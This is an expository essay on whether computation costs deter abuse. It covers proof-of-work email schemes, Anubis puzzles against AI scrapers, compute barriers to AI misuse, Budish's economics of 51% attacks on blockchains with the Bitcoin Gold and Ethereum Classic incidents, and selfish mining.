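# Compute cost as a deterrent to AI misuse, compared with proof-of-work blockchains

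## Proof of work, compute costs and when an attack pays

Proof of work is a puzzle that takes much more computation to solve than to check, used to make an action expensive. Two computer scientists first proposed it in 1992 as a way to make people spend processor time, instead of money, to send email. Bitcoin later used the same kind of puzzle to make its shared record of payments expensive to rewrite, and some websites now set one for each visitor to slow down programs that collect text for AI companies. Running the most capable AI models also takes a great deal of computation, which the user usually pays for, although nobody designed this as a defence. Does the need for computation stop people who can profit from misuse?

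The first careful attempt at an answer concerned spam, or unsolicited bulk email.

### A charge on email

Most proof-of-work schemes use a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one character gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows how to choose a text that will give a desired output. Solving a puzzle therefore takes trial and error. The solver adds a number to the end of a message and computes the hash. If the output starts with n zeros, the number is a solution; if not, the solver tries another. Each try has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success, so a solver needs 2ⁿ tries on average. That is about 65,000 tries for sixteen zeros, and each additional zero doubles the number. Checking a solution takes one hash, however many zeros are required.

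Dwork and Naor (1992) made the original proposal in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. Their puzzles used different mathematics, such as extracting square roots modulo a large prime, but the plan was the same. The sender's computer calculates a "pricing function" of the message, the recipient and the time, and the recipient's mail program discards anything that arrives without a correct answer. Solving might take ten seconds and checking a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as much computation as solving one. If a bulk sender could do some preparation once and then solve each puzzle quickly, the burden would fall mainly on people who send few messages. Under the proposal, approved bulk mailers could pay a fee for a mathematical shortcut, and recipients could keep a list of friends whose mail needed no puzzle.

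Adam Back proposed Hashcash, the version with leading zeros, in 1997, without knowing of the earlier work. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) explains that each solution is tied to one recipient, who keeps a record of used solutions so that nobody can use one twice. An attacker could still spend a year solving puzzles and release all the solutions on one day. *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) describes the aim as "you just want to block cheap robots", and nobody expected such a scheme to shut out automated senders altogether.

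### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle for sending an email should be. The first calculation assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A suitable PC cost about $500 and lasted about a thousand days, or 50 cents a day, and electricity and a share of a network line brought the total to roughly a dollar. A spammer who ran a hundred machines and wanted $100 a day in profit therefore had to take in two dollars per machine per day. The going rate for spam was about 0.005 cents per email, but spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford that price again. At that price, a machine earns two dollars by sending 2,000 emails, so each puzzle must take it 43.2 seconds to keep it from sending more than that in a day.

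The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 was about 33 times ordinary use. But spammers would buy fast machines, while everybody else would use what they already had. The best puzzles at the time for reducing this difference relied more on memory speed than on processor speed, and they still left a factor of four between the fastest and slowest machines. That factor cuts the margin from 33 to about 8.

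Their second calculation accounts for the many spammers who, instead of buying computers, used other people's PCs hijacked by viruses. Estimates of the number of machines infected by a single virus, MyDoom, ran from half a million to three million. With a million hijacked machines, spammers could have sent all the spam of June 2004, some 47 billion messages a day, at 47,000 per machine. Laurie and Clayton wanted to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email. That would limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, of computing per email. The limit is about four times average legitimate use.

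Most of the trouble comes from legitimate senders who send more email than average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's logs for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Some 93.5% of them sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. The 43-second puzzle would have prevented 0.62% of customers from sending their usual mail, and the 346-second puzzle 1.56%. When counted by the hour, the limits would have affected 5% and 13% of legitimate users, because spammers' machines run all night while many people switch theirs on just before they write. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme would be plausible only if the work that honest and dishonest senders can do differed by "many orders of magnitude".

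The two calculations describe different effects. A spammer who buys hardware pays for each puzzle, so a harder puzzle can make the business unprofitable. A spammer who has hijacked a million PCs pays almost nothing, whatever the difficulty, and the puzzle only limits how many messages go out per day, a limit the spammer can raise by hijacking more PCs. John Levine wrote on CircleID in 2006 that Dwork had agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion titled *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton argued that spam is profitable enough for its senders to buy computers if they cannot steal them, so a puzzle can only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

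Back objected that the calculations ignored a design that needs less computation, in which senders do the work only when they write to somebody for the first time. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, granted that this might change the numbers but thought it would bring many complications. The original aim had been to find out whether proof of work would be enough on its own.

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) was the second and fuller reply. It used the arithmetic from the first version of the paper it answered, in which a few figures differ slightly, but dropped the assumption that everyone must solve the same puzzle. In the simpler of its two designs, a new sender's first 14 emails each require 350 seconds of computation. If a spam filter flags none of them, the requirement falls to 10 seconds per email. A single flagged message raises it back to 350 seconds for the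 next 14. Liu and Camp simulated spammers and honest senders, assuming a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, in line with what vendors advertised. Spammers spent about 349 seconds per email and honest senders about 52.

The filter does not need to be that accurate. Liu and Camp's longer paper, *When Proof of Work Works* (2006), varied the filter's accuracy and found that it was not critical to how much a spammer has to compute, provided the work required per message was set suitably. Even if the filter catches only 30% of spam, the chance that it flagged at least one of a spammer's last 14 messages is 1 − 0.7¹⁴, or more than 99%. But because one flag in 14 messages is enough to trigger a penalty, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts about 13% of honest senders' messages inside a penalty period, and those messages account for most of the 52 seconds. A newcomer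 would also have to compute for about 80 minutes to send the first 14 emails.

Liu and Camp found a way to make spammers do more computation than honest senders, which Laurie and Clayton's analysis had lacked. But their scheme relies on a filter to distinguish the two groups, and the filter's results only set how hard each sender's puzzles are. At June 2004 volumes, a filter that caught 99% of spam would have cut spam to about 2% of the volume of legitimate email without any puzzles. A hijacked PC whose owner had a clean record would also get easy puzzles until the filter caught its first piece of spam.

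### Puzzles for AI scrapers

Email never widely adopted proof of work, but the idea has come back on the web. AI models can now solve many of the visual tests websites have used to tell people from programs, according to *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), and scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often pass themselves off as ordinary browsers. Anubis, software that site owners can put in front of their pages, makes each new visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before showing the page. Its developers explain on the waiting screen, Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, that the load is "ignorable" for one person but adds up for a mass scraper. They also call this a placeholder until they have better ways of recognising automated browsers.

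By default, the puzzle requires 16 zero bits, and one solution admits a visitor to the site for a week. Ormandy found in *Anubis* that in August 2025 the smallest free server on Google's cloud could compute about two million hashes a second, enough to solve a puzzle in about a thirtieth of a second. Ormandy used the 11,508 people who had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of websites using it, and calculated that about six minutes of that server's time would get a week's access to all of them, at a cost that rounds to zero. Dwork and Naor's overlooked condition fails here because a scraper can solve one puzzle and then fetch pages for seven days.

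That estimate assumes one solution per site, but a scraper that spreads its requests over many internet addresses needs one per address. A site operator who posts as Symbiote had just counted over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses. Another forum member, NobodyNada, redid the calculation for that case and found that scraping one site would cost about 10 cents, and all 11,508 would cost $1,000. With a puzzle that took a server one second to solve, the figures would be $2 to $3 and around $30,000. NobodyNada thought even these amounts might persuade some scrapers to respect a site's limits on request rates, but added that scrapers pay nothing if the addresses belong to hijacked computers, as Symbiote believed they did.

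Websites can't simply make the puzzles harder, either. When someone in the same discussion imagined a charge of two cents per page, jsnell replied that this would take two hours of computation on a server processor and ten on a phone, and that real visitors would put up with perhaps a ten-thousandth of that. At the level visitors would tolerate, a hundred billion pages would cost a scraper $200,000. Scrapers can also solve the puzzles much faster than visitors can. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) gives rough timings for the default puzzle of 1.3 milliseconds in a purpose-built program and 130 in a web browser. This hundredfold advantage is far larger than the factor of four that worried Laurie and Clayton.

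Kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system, has tested this in practice. According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, its administrators tried blocking addresses and then whole networks, until the scrapers moved to millions of home and mobile connections. They then installed Anubis, which worked for a while. By August 2026, according to Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, the site was receiving about 6 million requests a day for pages that each show a single change to the code, and Anubis was blocking around two-thirds of them. An administrator posting as Ryabitsev-Prime gave a lower share, 45%, even with some other checks added, and said that scrapers were solving puzzles sixteen times harder than the default. The puzzle therefore stops many requests, presumably from programs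 whose owners have not bothered to solve it. The rest keep 14 processor cores permanently busy, more than all legitimate use of the site combined, according to Ryabitsev's *Creepy crawlies* (2026). Anybody can download the complete history for free in one go, so people whose scrapers solve puzzles to fetch it page by page can hardly be watching their computing costs closely.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recommends using proof of work to complement stronger methods of telling automated visitors from people. Liu and Camp reached roughly the same conclusion about email.

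### The profit condition

Spam and scraping have the same economics, and a single inequality covers both. An attack pays when

**pV > C + F**

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what the attacker gains from a success, C is what the attempt costs, and F is the expected penalty: the chance of punishment multiplied by how much it would hurt. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, use the same condition without the F in a study of puzzles that protect small networked devices. Even they conclude that organised criminals call for detection as well as harder puzzles, and they leave out states with unlimited budgets. The condition assumes an attacker who wants to come out ahead. Someone who attacks out of conviction or spite may accept a loss, unless we count the satisfaction as part of V.

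This example uses Laurie and Clayton's figures. They put the response rate to spam at about 0.003%, so p = 0.00003 for each email. V is the advertiser's profit on a sale. In 2004 a mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85, while one seller of fake medicine charged $59.95 for something that cost $2.50 to make. The $5 item in the table is invented for contrast. C is either the market price of 0.005 cents per email or the 0.1 cents that a 43-second puzzle would add in machine costs and the spammer's wages. The last column adds F, an invented penalty equal to a one-in-a-million chance of a $1,000 fine, or 0.1 cents per email.

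| Product | V | pV per email | Pays at C = 0.005 cents? | Pays at C = 0.1 cents? | Pays at C = 0.1 and F = 0.1 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap item | $5.00 | 0.015 cents | Yes | No | No |
| Mortgage lead | $50.00 | 0.150 cents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake medicine | $57.45 | 0.172 cents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mobile phone sale | $85.00 | 0.255 cents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Making email twenty times as expensive stops only the seller of the cheap item. In general, raising the cost from C to C′ stops attacks whose expected gain, less any expected penalty, lies between the two. More profitable attacks continue, but earn less. In this example, sending spam no longer pays if the profit per sale is below $33.33. Stopping the phone seller too would require a puzzle that takes about 110 seconds, which would reduce the margin protecting legitimate senders from 8 to about 3.

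The line also moves when p changes. In 2003, spam advertising a novelty deck of cards drew a response rate of 0.0127%, about four times the usual rate. At that rate, a product needs to earn only $7.87 per sale to cover the same 0.1 cents. An attacker who succeeds more often can therefore offset a rise in computing costs. Everyone who sends an email bears C, the cost of the puzzle, whereas the penalty F falls only on spammers, barring mistakes, a difference the table cannot show.

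### Three compute barriers in AI

An AI model that writes text or computer code consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running it to get output is called inference, and sellers charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text that is often a little shorter than a word. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

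A compute barrier is any obstacle to misuse that consists of having to pay for computation, and with AI it can take three forms.

The price of using a frontier model is the closest equivalent to the email puzzle, because the attacker pays it again for every attempt. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and each fraud attempt uses two million, so C is $20. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, the attacker can expect to spend $1,000 per success. Leaving penalties aside, the fraud pays whenever a success brings in more than that. Doubling the price to $20 per million tokens would raise the break-even point to $2,000, but it would also double the bills of honest customers, who may well be more sensitive to price than attackers. An attacker who uses somebody else's account avoids the bill altogether, just as a spammer with hijacked PCs avoids solving the puzzles on their own machines.

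A second barrier is the amount of computation needed to train a model with a dangerous capability, or to run an existing model for long enough to produce it. Below that amount, p is close to zero and no prize is large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Above it, p may rise steeply. This barrier can also stop people who would find the attack profitable, since someone who expects to gain ten million dollars by spending five million may be unable to raise the five million. It works only while attackers can't obtain the required computation, and the amount required for a given capability changes over time.

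Finally, there is the cost of obtaining the model itself. An attacker might train one, steal the weights, or train a copy on the answers that the original gives to many queries, which is known as model extraction. Whichever it is, the attacker pays once. If the model costs K to obtain and c per attempt to run, then over N attempts the cost of each is

C = K/N + c

and the first term shrinks with every use. A model that costs a million dollars to obtain adds $10,000 to each of a hundred attempts and $10 to each of a hundred thousand. Dwork and Naor chose their functions so that no sender could spread the work in this way. A set of weights allows exactly that, and with an open-weight model K is close to zero from the start.

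## What it costs to outspend a blockchain's honest miners

An attacker who wants to rewrite Bitcoin's record of payments has to keep solving puzzles faster than all the other participants combined. Those participants earn money for solving puzzles, so the price of an attack depends on how much the honest participants spend.

### Blocks, rewards and double spends

The design comes from *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008), which an unknown person or group published under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. A blockchain is a list of payments that many computers keep copies of, with no bank in charge. New payments go into a public waiting list. Participants called miners gather one or two thousand of them into a block, then try to solve a Hashcash-style puzzle based on its contents. Each block contains the previous block's hash. Changing an old payment would change its block's hash and break the link to every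 later block, so a forger would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and every block after it.

A miner who finds a solution sends the block to the others, who check it and start on the next. The winner receives newly created coins, which have been 3.125 bitcoins per block since April 2024, and the fees attached to the payments. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) puts the average reward in recent years at about $250,000. Roughly every two weeks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a block still arrives about every ten minutes. More miners therefore make each block harder to find without increasing the number of blocks.

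Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same moment, which leaves two versions of the record. Honest miners, those who follow the rules, then build on whichever version contains the most work. This is the longest-chain rule, and it makes a double spend possible:

1. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, and honest miners include the payment in a block.
2. Starting from the block before that one, the attacker secretly builds a rival chain in which the same coins go to another of the attacker's own accounts.
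3. The exchange waits for a few more blocks, commonly six, and then credits the payment. The attacker withdraws dollars or some other currency.
4. The attacker publishes the secret chain. If it is longer, the honest miners switch to it, and the payment to the exchange disappears.

The attacker now has both the coins and the dollars. Attackers can't spend other people's coins without the owners' private keys. They can reverse only their own payments, so the possible gain depends on how much one person can spend or exchange within a few hours.

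### Nakamoto's two arguments

Suppose the attacker has a share q of all the computing power and honest miners have the rest, p = 1 − q. Each new block belongs to the attacker with probability q. Let a be the chance that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. Either the attacker finds the next block and is level, or the honest miners find it and the attacker has two blocks to make up, one after the other. So a = q + pa², and the solution that applies when honest miners are in the majority is a = q/p. Making up z blocks means doing this z times, which gives

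**chance of catching up from z blocks behind = (q/p)ᶻ**

An attacker who has 10% of the network's computing power and is six blocks behind has a (1/9)⁶ chance of ever catching up, or about one in 530,000. With 30% of the power, the chance is about one in 160.

An exchange that has waited for z blocks doesn't know how far behind the attacker is, because the attacker has been mining in secret the whole time. Nakamoto assumed that the honest blocks arrived at their average pace. The number k of secret blocks then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting random events, with mean λ = zq/p. Combining the chance of each k with the chance of catching up from there gives

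**P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z**

| Blocks waited (z) | Attacker with 10% of the power | Attacker with 30% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.091% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 0.00012% | 4.2% |

To bring the risk below 0.1%, the recipient has to wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, 24 against one with 30%, and 340, or more than two days, against one with 45%. These figures are a little optimistic because they assume that honest blocks arrive at their average pace. Block times are actually random, and accounting for this raises a 10% attacker's chance of beating a six-block wait from the 0.024% given by Nakamoto's formula to 0.059%. The risk still falls very quickly with each block.

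It stops falling when q reaches one half. The attacker then catches up sooner or later from any distance, and waiting only changes how long that takes. Rewriting recent history with more than half of the computing power is a majority attack, or "51% attack". (Miners with less than half can gain in a different way, by withholding blocks, but that brings them extra rewards and does not reverse payments.)

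John Levine, who had earlier pointed out that hijacked computers defeated email puzzles, raised the same problem with Bitcoin within days of its announcement. *The 51% Attack* (Nakamoto, 2008) reproduces the exchange, in which Levine objected that criminals routinely controlled 100,000 machines or more. The probability formula does not protect against such an attacker, but Nakamoto's paper also makes an economic argument. An attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners could use it to take back payments or to earn new coins, and "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because honest mining would bring in more new coins than everyone else combined, while fraud would undermine the value of the attacker's own holdings.

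Nakamoto gave no figures for this claim. It treats fraud and mining as alternatives, but an attacker whose secret chain wins also collects the rewards for every block in it. The claim also leaves out the size of the fraud. Some evidence supports Nakamoto. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues credit cooperation with keeping the system safe when mining was less widely spread than the design intended. But there was very little to steal in Bitcoin's early days, when it was unusual to buy even a pizza with it.

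### Three equations

Budish's *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) put the size of the fraud back into the calculation. The fuller version, *Trust at Scale*, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

The argument starts with what honest miners spend. Let N be the number of units of computing power at work, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to find a block, including electricity and wear on the machine, and R the block reward. Each unit wins R with probability 1/N. If R/N is greater than c, mining is profitable and more people start doing it. If it is less, some stop. Entry and exit continue until

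**(1) Nc = R**

so miners together spend about as much as they receive.

Now an outsider arrives with A times the honest miners' power, where A is more than 1, and needs it for the time in which the honest miners find t blocks. This costs AtNc. In the profit condition from the previous section, a majority attacker's chance of success is close to 1, and in an anonymous system with no courts behind it the expected penalty is close to zero. Deterrence then requires only that the cost exceed the gain, V:

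**(2) AtNc > V**

Replacing Nc with R gives

**(3) R > V / (At)**

The left side is a payment users must make for every block, indefinitely, while the right side is a fraction of what an attacker could gain once. Budish compares this to Visa customers having to pay fees every ten minutes that are large relative to the proceeds of a successful attack on Visa.

The size of this fraction depends on A and t. In Budish's main example, the attacker spends an hour sending payments to exchanges, then waits another hour for the last of them to clear, 12 blocks in all. The cheapest plan is to bring 1.43 times the honest miners' power, or 59% of the new total. The attack then takes about 14 blocks' time on average, so the attacker spends as much as the honest miners do over 1.43 × 14 = 20 blocks, and R has to be at least a twentieth of V. An attacker with only 51.2% of the power would spend three times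 as much, because the secret chain would pull ahead so slowly that the attack would take 57 blocks' time.

At a reward of $250,000 per block, the attack would cost 20 × $250,000, or $5 million. By equation (3), Bitcoin's payments to miners would therefore deter a double spend worth $4 million but not one worth $6 million. The table gives the payments required for other amounts.

| Possible gain from an attack | Required reward per block | Required payments per year | Cost per payment, at 2,000 per block |
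|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $2.6 million | 2.5 cents |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $2.6 billion | $25 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $263 trillion | $2.5 million |

Every column grows in proportion to the first, so protecting a thousand times as much value costs a thousand times as much, and protection against a $40 billion attack would take the whole world's annual output. Ordinary cryptography gets far more protection from its computation, because one more bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the owner. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained in 2016 that with proof of work "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio". The problem is worst for small payments, because each needs the same protection as the largest payment the system allows. Someone buying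 coffee on a blockchain that could withstand a billion-dollar attack would have to contribute $25,000.

Longer waits help because the attacker has to keep the majority for longer. If sending the payments and waiting for them to clear takes a week, the required reward falls from 5% of the possible gain to 0.09%. Even then, withstanding a billion-dollar attack costs $48 billion a year.

These figures also overstate the attacker's net cost. An attack that costs AtNc produces about At blocks, each worth R. By equation (1), the total block rewards equal the cost of the attack, so the net cost is zero. This result requires that the attacker's computing costs no more than the honest miners', that the puzzle gets no harder during the attack, and that the coin keeps its price. Budish considers it unrealistic to assume no friction, but the result removes most of the dilemma that Nakamoto expected to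 keep a powerful miner honest.

### Machines that lose their value

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, although a large exchange might well have credited someone with more than $5 million in two hours. Budish attributes this to the hardware. Since 2013, miners have mostly used chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. These chips are so much more efficient than ordinary processors that Budish estimates all of Amazon's cloud computers together would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's computing power. An attacker therefore needs the specialized machines. If the attack destroys confidence in Bitcoin, those machines become worthless, and the attacker loses the full price of the machines instead of two hours' running costs.

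Budish assumes that 40% of miners' spending, or $100,000 of each $250,000 reward, pays for machines. Because the machines go out of date quickly and mining is risky, their owners need a return of about 50% a year, or roughly 0.0008% per ten-minute block. At that rate, $100,000 per block is the return on $12.5 billion of machines. This is close to the $11.5 billion retail price of the roughly 2.3 million latest machines that would have been needed to match Bitcoin's computing power in August 2023. So an outsider would have to put $12.5 billion at risk instead of $5 million, or 2,500 times as much.

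A permanent 40% fall in the value of Bitcoin's block reward would be enough to make the mining machines worthless, because the remaining income would cover only electricity. A 20% fall would halve their value.

But the protection depends on Bitcoin being easy to ruin, which is bad for everyone who holds it and gives speculators who have bet on a lower price a reason to attack. In April 2024, outstanding Bitcoin futures, contracts that allow such bets, came to about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. When Budish wrote the first version of his paper in 2018, the Chicago exchanges had about $160 million. If the price holds up after an attack, the attacker can go back to ordinary mining with the same machines, and the cost of the attack is $5 million again.

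The special machines also have to stay scarce. Budish points out that an older model may sell for almost nothing because it uses too much electricity to mine at a profit, but the electricity hardly matters to an attacker who needs the machine for two hours. If Bitcoin's price crashed for some unrelated reason, many such machines could come onto the market. Nakamoto's original plan was instead "one-CPU-one-vote", with ordinary people mining on ordinary computers, and Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* observes that Bitcoin may be robust only because technology has undermined that principle.

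### Renting a majority

Many smaller cryptocurrencies stayed closer to the original plan by choosing puzzles that suit graphics cards, which people also use for games, design work and AI. Owners can rent out their cards' computing power through online markets, and a renter loses nothing if the coin collapses. An attacker who rents therefore pays only for the hours used, as in the first version of Budish's model. About two weeks after Budish's first public draft, dated 3 May 2018, someone attacked Bitcoin Gold, a 2017 offshoot of Bitcoin that had changed the puzzle to suit graphics cards.

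Budish lists the majority attacks on Bitcoin Gold and on Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum:

| Attack | Longest stretch rewritten | Taken | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 blocks | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 blocks | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 blocks | $72,000 | $190 million |
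| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks | $5.6 million | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks | $1.7 million | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks | Unknown | $760 million |

The amounts attackers took come from press reports and are not always firm. *Ethereum Classic Hit by 51% Attack Allegedly Worth $460,000* (McIntosh, 2019) gives that figure for the January 2019 attack, but a later update adds that the exchange Coinbase put the total at more than $1.1 million. Another exchange, Gate.io, reported that $271,500 had left its accounts.

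The list doesn't include costs, but Budish's equations allow a rough estimate for Bitcoin Gold in 2018. Bitcoin Gold had kept Bitcoin's reward, then 12.5 coins per block. About 17 million coins existed, worth a billion dollars in total, so each block's reward was worth about $735. Rewriting 22 blocks by the cheapest method costs about 33 times the block reward, or $25,000. The $18.6 million may have been taken over several rewrites, but even ten of that length would have cost only about $250,000.

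Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* gives a better estimate for the Ethereum Classic attack that ended on 1 August 2020, based on prices on NiceHash, a market for rented mining power. The price of the relevant type of mining power rose to a record when the attack started and fell back when it ended. Renting all the power on offer for half a day would have cost 17.5 bitcoins. This estimate assumes the attacker rented all of it, which Bitquery could not confirm, though the amount was of the same order as the whole network's power.

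A second analysis, Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, valued the rented mining power at $192,000 and reconstructed the attack by comparing the two versions of the chain. In the three days before the attack, the attacker withdrew 807,000 coins from an exchange. The attacker then began mining in secret, recording transfers of those coins to other private accounts in the hidden blocks while sending the same coins back to the exchange on the public chain. The exchange credited the deposits, giving the attacker several hours to sell the coins. About twelve hours after starting to mine, the attacker published more than 3,500 hidden blocks, which erased the deposits from the chain.

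The double spend was worth $5.6 million, about 29 times the rent. The attacker also collected 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000, which covered nearly half the rent. That is close to the share expected from the zero-cost result, since the attacker was paying twice the usual price for computing power, according to Bitquery.

The exchange was OKEx. According to its own report (OKEx, 2020), the attacker opened five accounts there, funded them with the cryptocurrency Zcash, and exchanged the Zcash for Ethereum Classic. CoinDesk reported that OKEx refunded its customers in full and considered dropping the coin. The Block (2020) asked several other exchanges how they were responding, and most had suspended deposits and withdrawals of Ethereum Classic and lengthened their waiting times. Longer waits make the next attack more expensive, but slowly. At $192,000 for twelve hours, each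 extra hour adds $16,000 to the attacker's rent, so an exchange would have had to wait about two weeks before a $5.6 million double spend became unprofitable.

When Ethereum Classic suffered its third 51% attack in a month, renting enough computing power to match the whole network would in theory have cost $4,860 an hour, The Block reported in *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020). At that price, the attack, which affected 7,000 blocks, or about a day's worth, would have cost about $125,000.

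The last column of the table is relevant to the argument about confidence, because two successful attacks in a week and the threat of removal from a major exchange took only about 12% off the value of all Ethereum Classic coins between 31 July and 28 August. If Bitcoin's holders reacted as calmly, its special mining machines would lose less than a third of their value. Bitcoin is a far larger coin and an attack on it would make much bigger news, but a defender can't count on a collapse.

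### Objections to Budish

The most common objection is that Bitcoin works. Budish replies that the argument is conditional. Bitcoin's present uses may offer too little to an attacker who would have to risk $12.5 billion of machines, but if banks and companies began to move ordinary financial sums across it, the possible gain would grow, and the payments to miners would have to grow with it. The weak point in this reply is V, which Budish admits there is no perfect way to model. The figures above assume that somebody can exchange a billion dollars' worth of coins in a couple of hours without arousing suspicion, and some exchanges might refuse. Even so, the ratio of gain to cost does not depend on the value of V.

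The economists Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi argue that one should compare Bitcoin's costs with those of banks and card companies, which use their market power to charge high fees. Budish accepts the comparison for today's costs, but those fees do not have to rise a thousandfold when the sums at stake do.

Another proposal is to fit more payments into each block. The reward per block in equation (3) doesn't depend on the number of payments, so a thousand times as many would cut each one's share of the cost of protection against a billion-dollar attack from $25,000 to $25. Budish calls this promising but notes that more payments may also give an attacker more to steal. A variant uses the blockchain only to settle large balances after long waits and keeps small payments off it, but then something else has to make the small payments trustworthy.

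Moroz and colleagues proposed in 2020 that victims could counterattack. An exchange that had lost money, for example, could rent a majority of the mining power and extend the original chain until it was the longest again, which would restore the deposit. An attacker who expected this might not attack at all. Budish finds the game theory sound but notes that every large recipient of payments would have to be ready to mount a majority attack at very short notice.

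In 2022, Ethereum replaced proof of work with a system in which participants lock up coins as a deposit. The software can destroy the deposits of those who sign two conflicting records. This makes an attacker lose capital without the whole system collapsing, but Budish and two co-authors have shown that it works only if messages cross the network within a known time and the attacker has less than two-thirds of all deposits. Leshno, Pass and Shi propose halting the blockchain as soon as conflicting payments appear. This would prevent double-spending, but people outside the system would have to restart it.

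Many of Budish's critics said that people would step in after an attack on Bitcoin itself. Some meant the police and courts, which Budish agrees could work, though Nakamoto had wanted a system that did not need them. Others expected Bitcoin's developers and users to agree on a new version of the software that cancelled the attacker's chain and perhaps changed the puzzle to make the attacker's machines useless. A bank that had lost a billion dollars would then depend on an informal group of enthusiasts to take its side. Changing the puzzle would also ruin the honest miners, who use the same machines. Buterin argued in 2016 that changing the puzzle works only once, because everyone then mines on general-purpose hardware and the attacker can come back "again and again".

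## Selfish mining: profiting with less than half the computing power

Budish's calculations concern an attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed that a group with just over a third of the total power could raise its income by keeping new blocks secret for a while, and that an even smaller group could do so in favourable conditions. They called this selfish mining. The common view in Bitcoin's first few years had been that anyone with less than half the power had no reason to break the rules. The extra income from selfish mining comes out of other miners' rewards, so it does not by itself reverse any payments.

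### Holding blocks back

Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' computing power and divide the rewards, because a single home machine might wait years to find a block on its own. An honest pool publishes each block as soon as it finds it. A selfish pool keeps the block secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else is still working on a puzzle the pool has already solved. What the pool does next depends on its lead, which is how many blocks longer its secret branch is than the public chain.

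| Pool's lead | If the pool finds the next block | If honest miners find the next block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It keeps the block secret, and the lead becomes 1 | It accepts their block and starts again from there |
| 1 | It keeps the block secret, and the lead becomes 2 | It publishes its own block at once, which creates a tie |
| Tie | It publishes the new block and earns both rewards | If they built on the pool's block, each side earns one reward; if not, they earn both |
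| 2 | It keeps the block secret, and the lead becomes 3 | It publishes both its blocks and earns both rewards, and their block drops out of the chain |
| 3 or more | It keeps the block secret, and the lead grows | It publishes one block, which is certain to earn a reward, and the lead shrinks by 1 |

A valid block that ends up outside the main chain is called an orphan and earns nothing. The pool risks having its own block orphaned only when its lead is one, because the honest miners may then draw level and win the tie. With a lead of two or more, the pool can always publish a longer branch before the honest miners catch up, and the blocks they found in the meantime become orphans. Even a long lead eventually shrinks to two, because the pool has less than half of the computing power.

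### What the pool earns

Let α be the pool's share of all computing power (the q of the double-spending formula). Let γ be the share of the honest miners' power that works on the pool's block in a tie. Bitcoin's software builds on whichever of two competing blocks arrives first, so γ depends on how fast the pool can spread its block after learning of a rival block.

Each new block belongs to the pool with probability α, which determines how often each lead in the table occurs. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards gives the pool's share of all blocks in the main chain:

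**R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]**

An honest pool earns R = α. A selfish pool with less than half of the power earns more than that when

**α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)**

If γ is 0, all the honest miners work on the rival block in a tie, and the threshold is one third. If γ is 1/2, they split evenly, and the threshold is one quarter. If γ is 1, the pool never loses a block, so a pool of any size gains.

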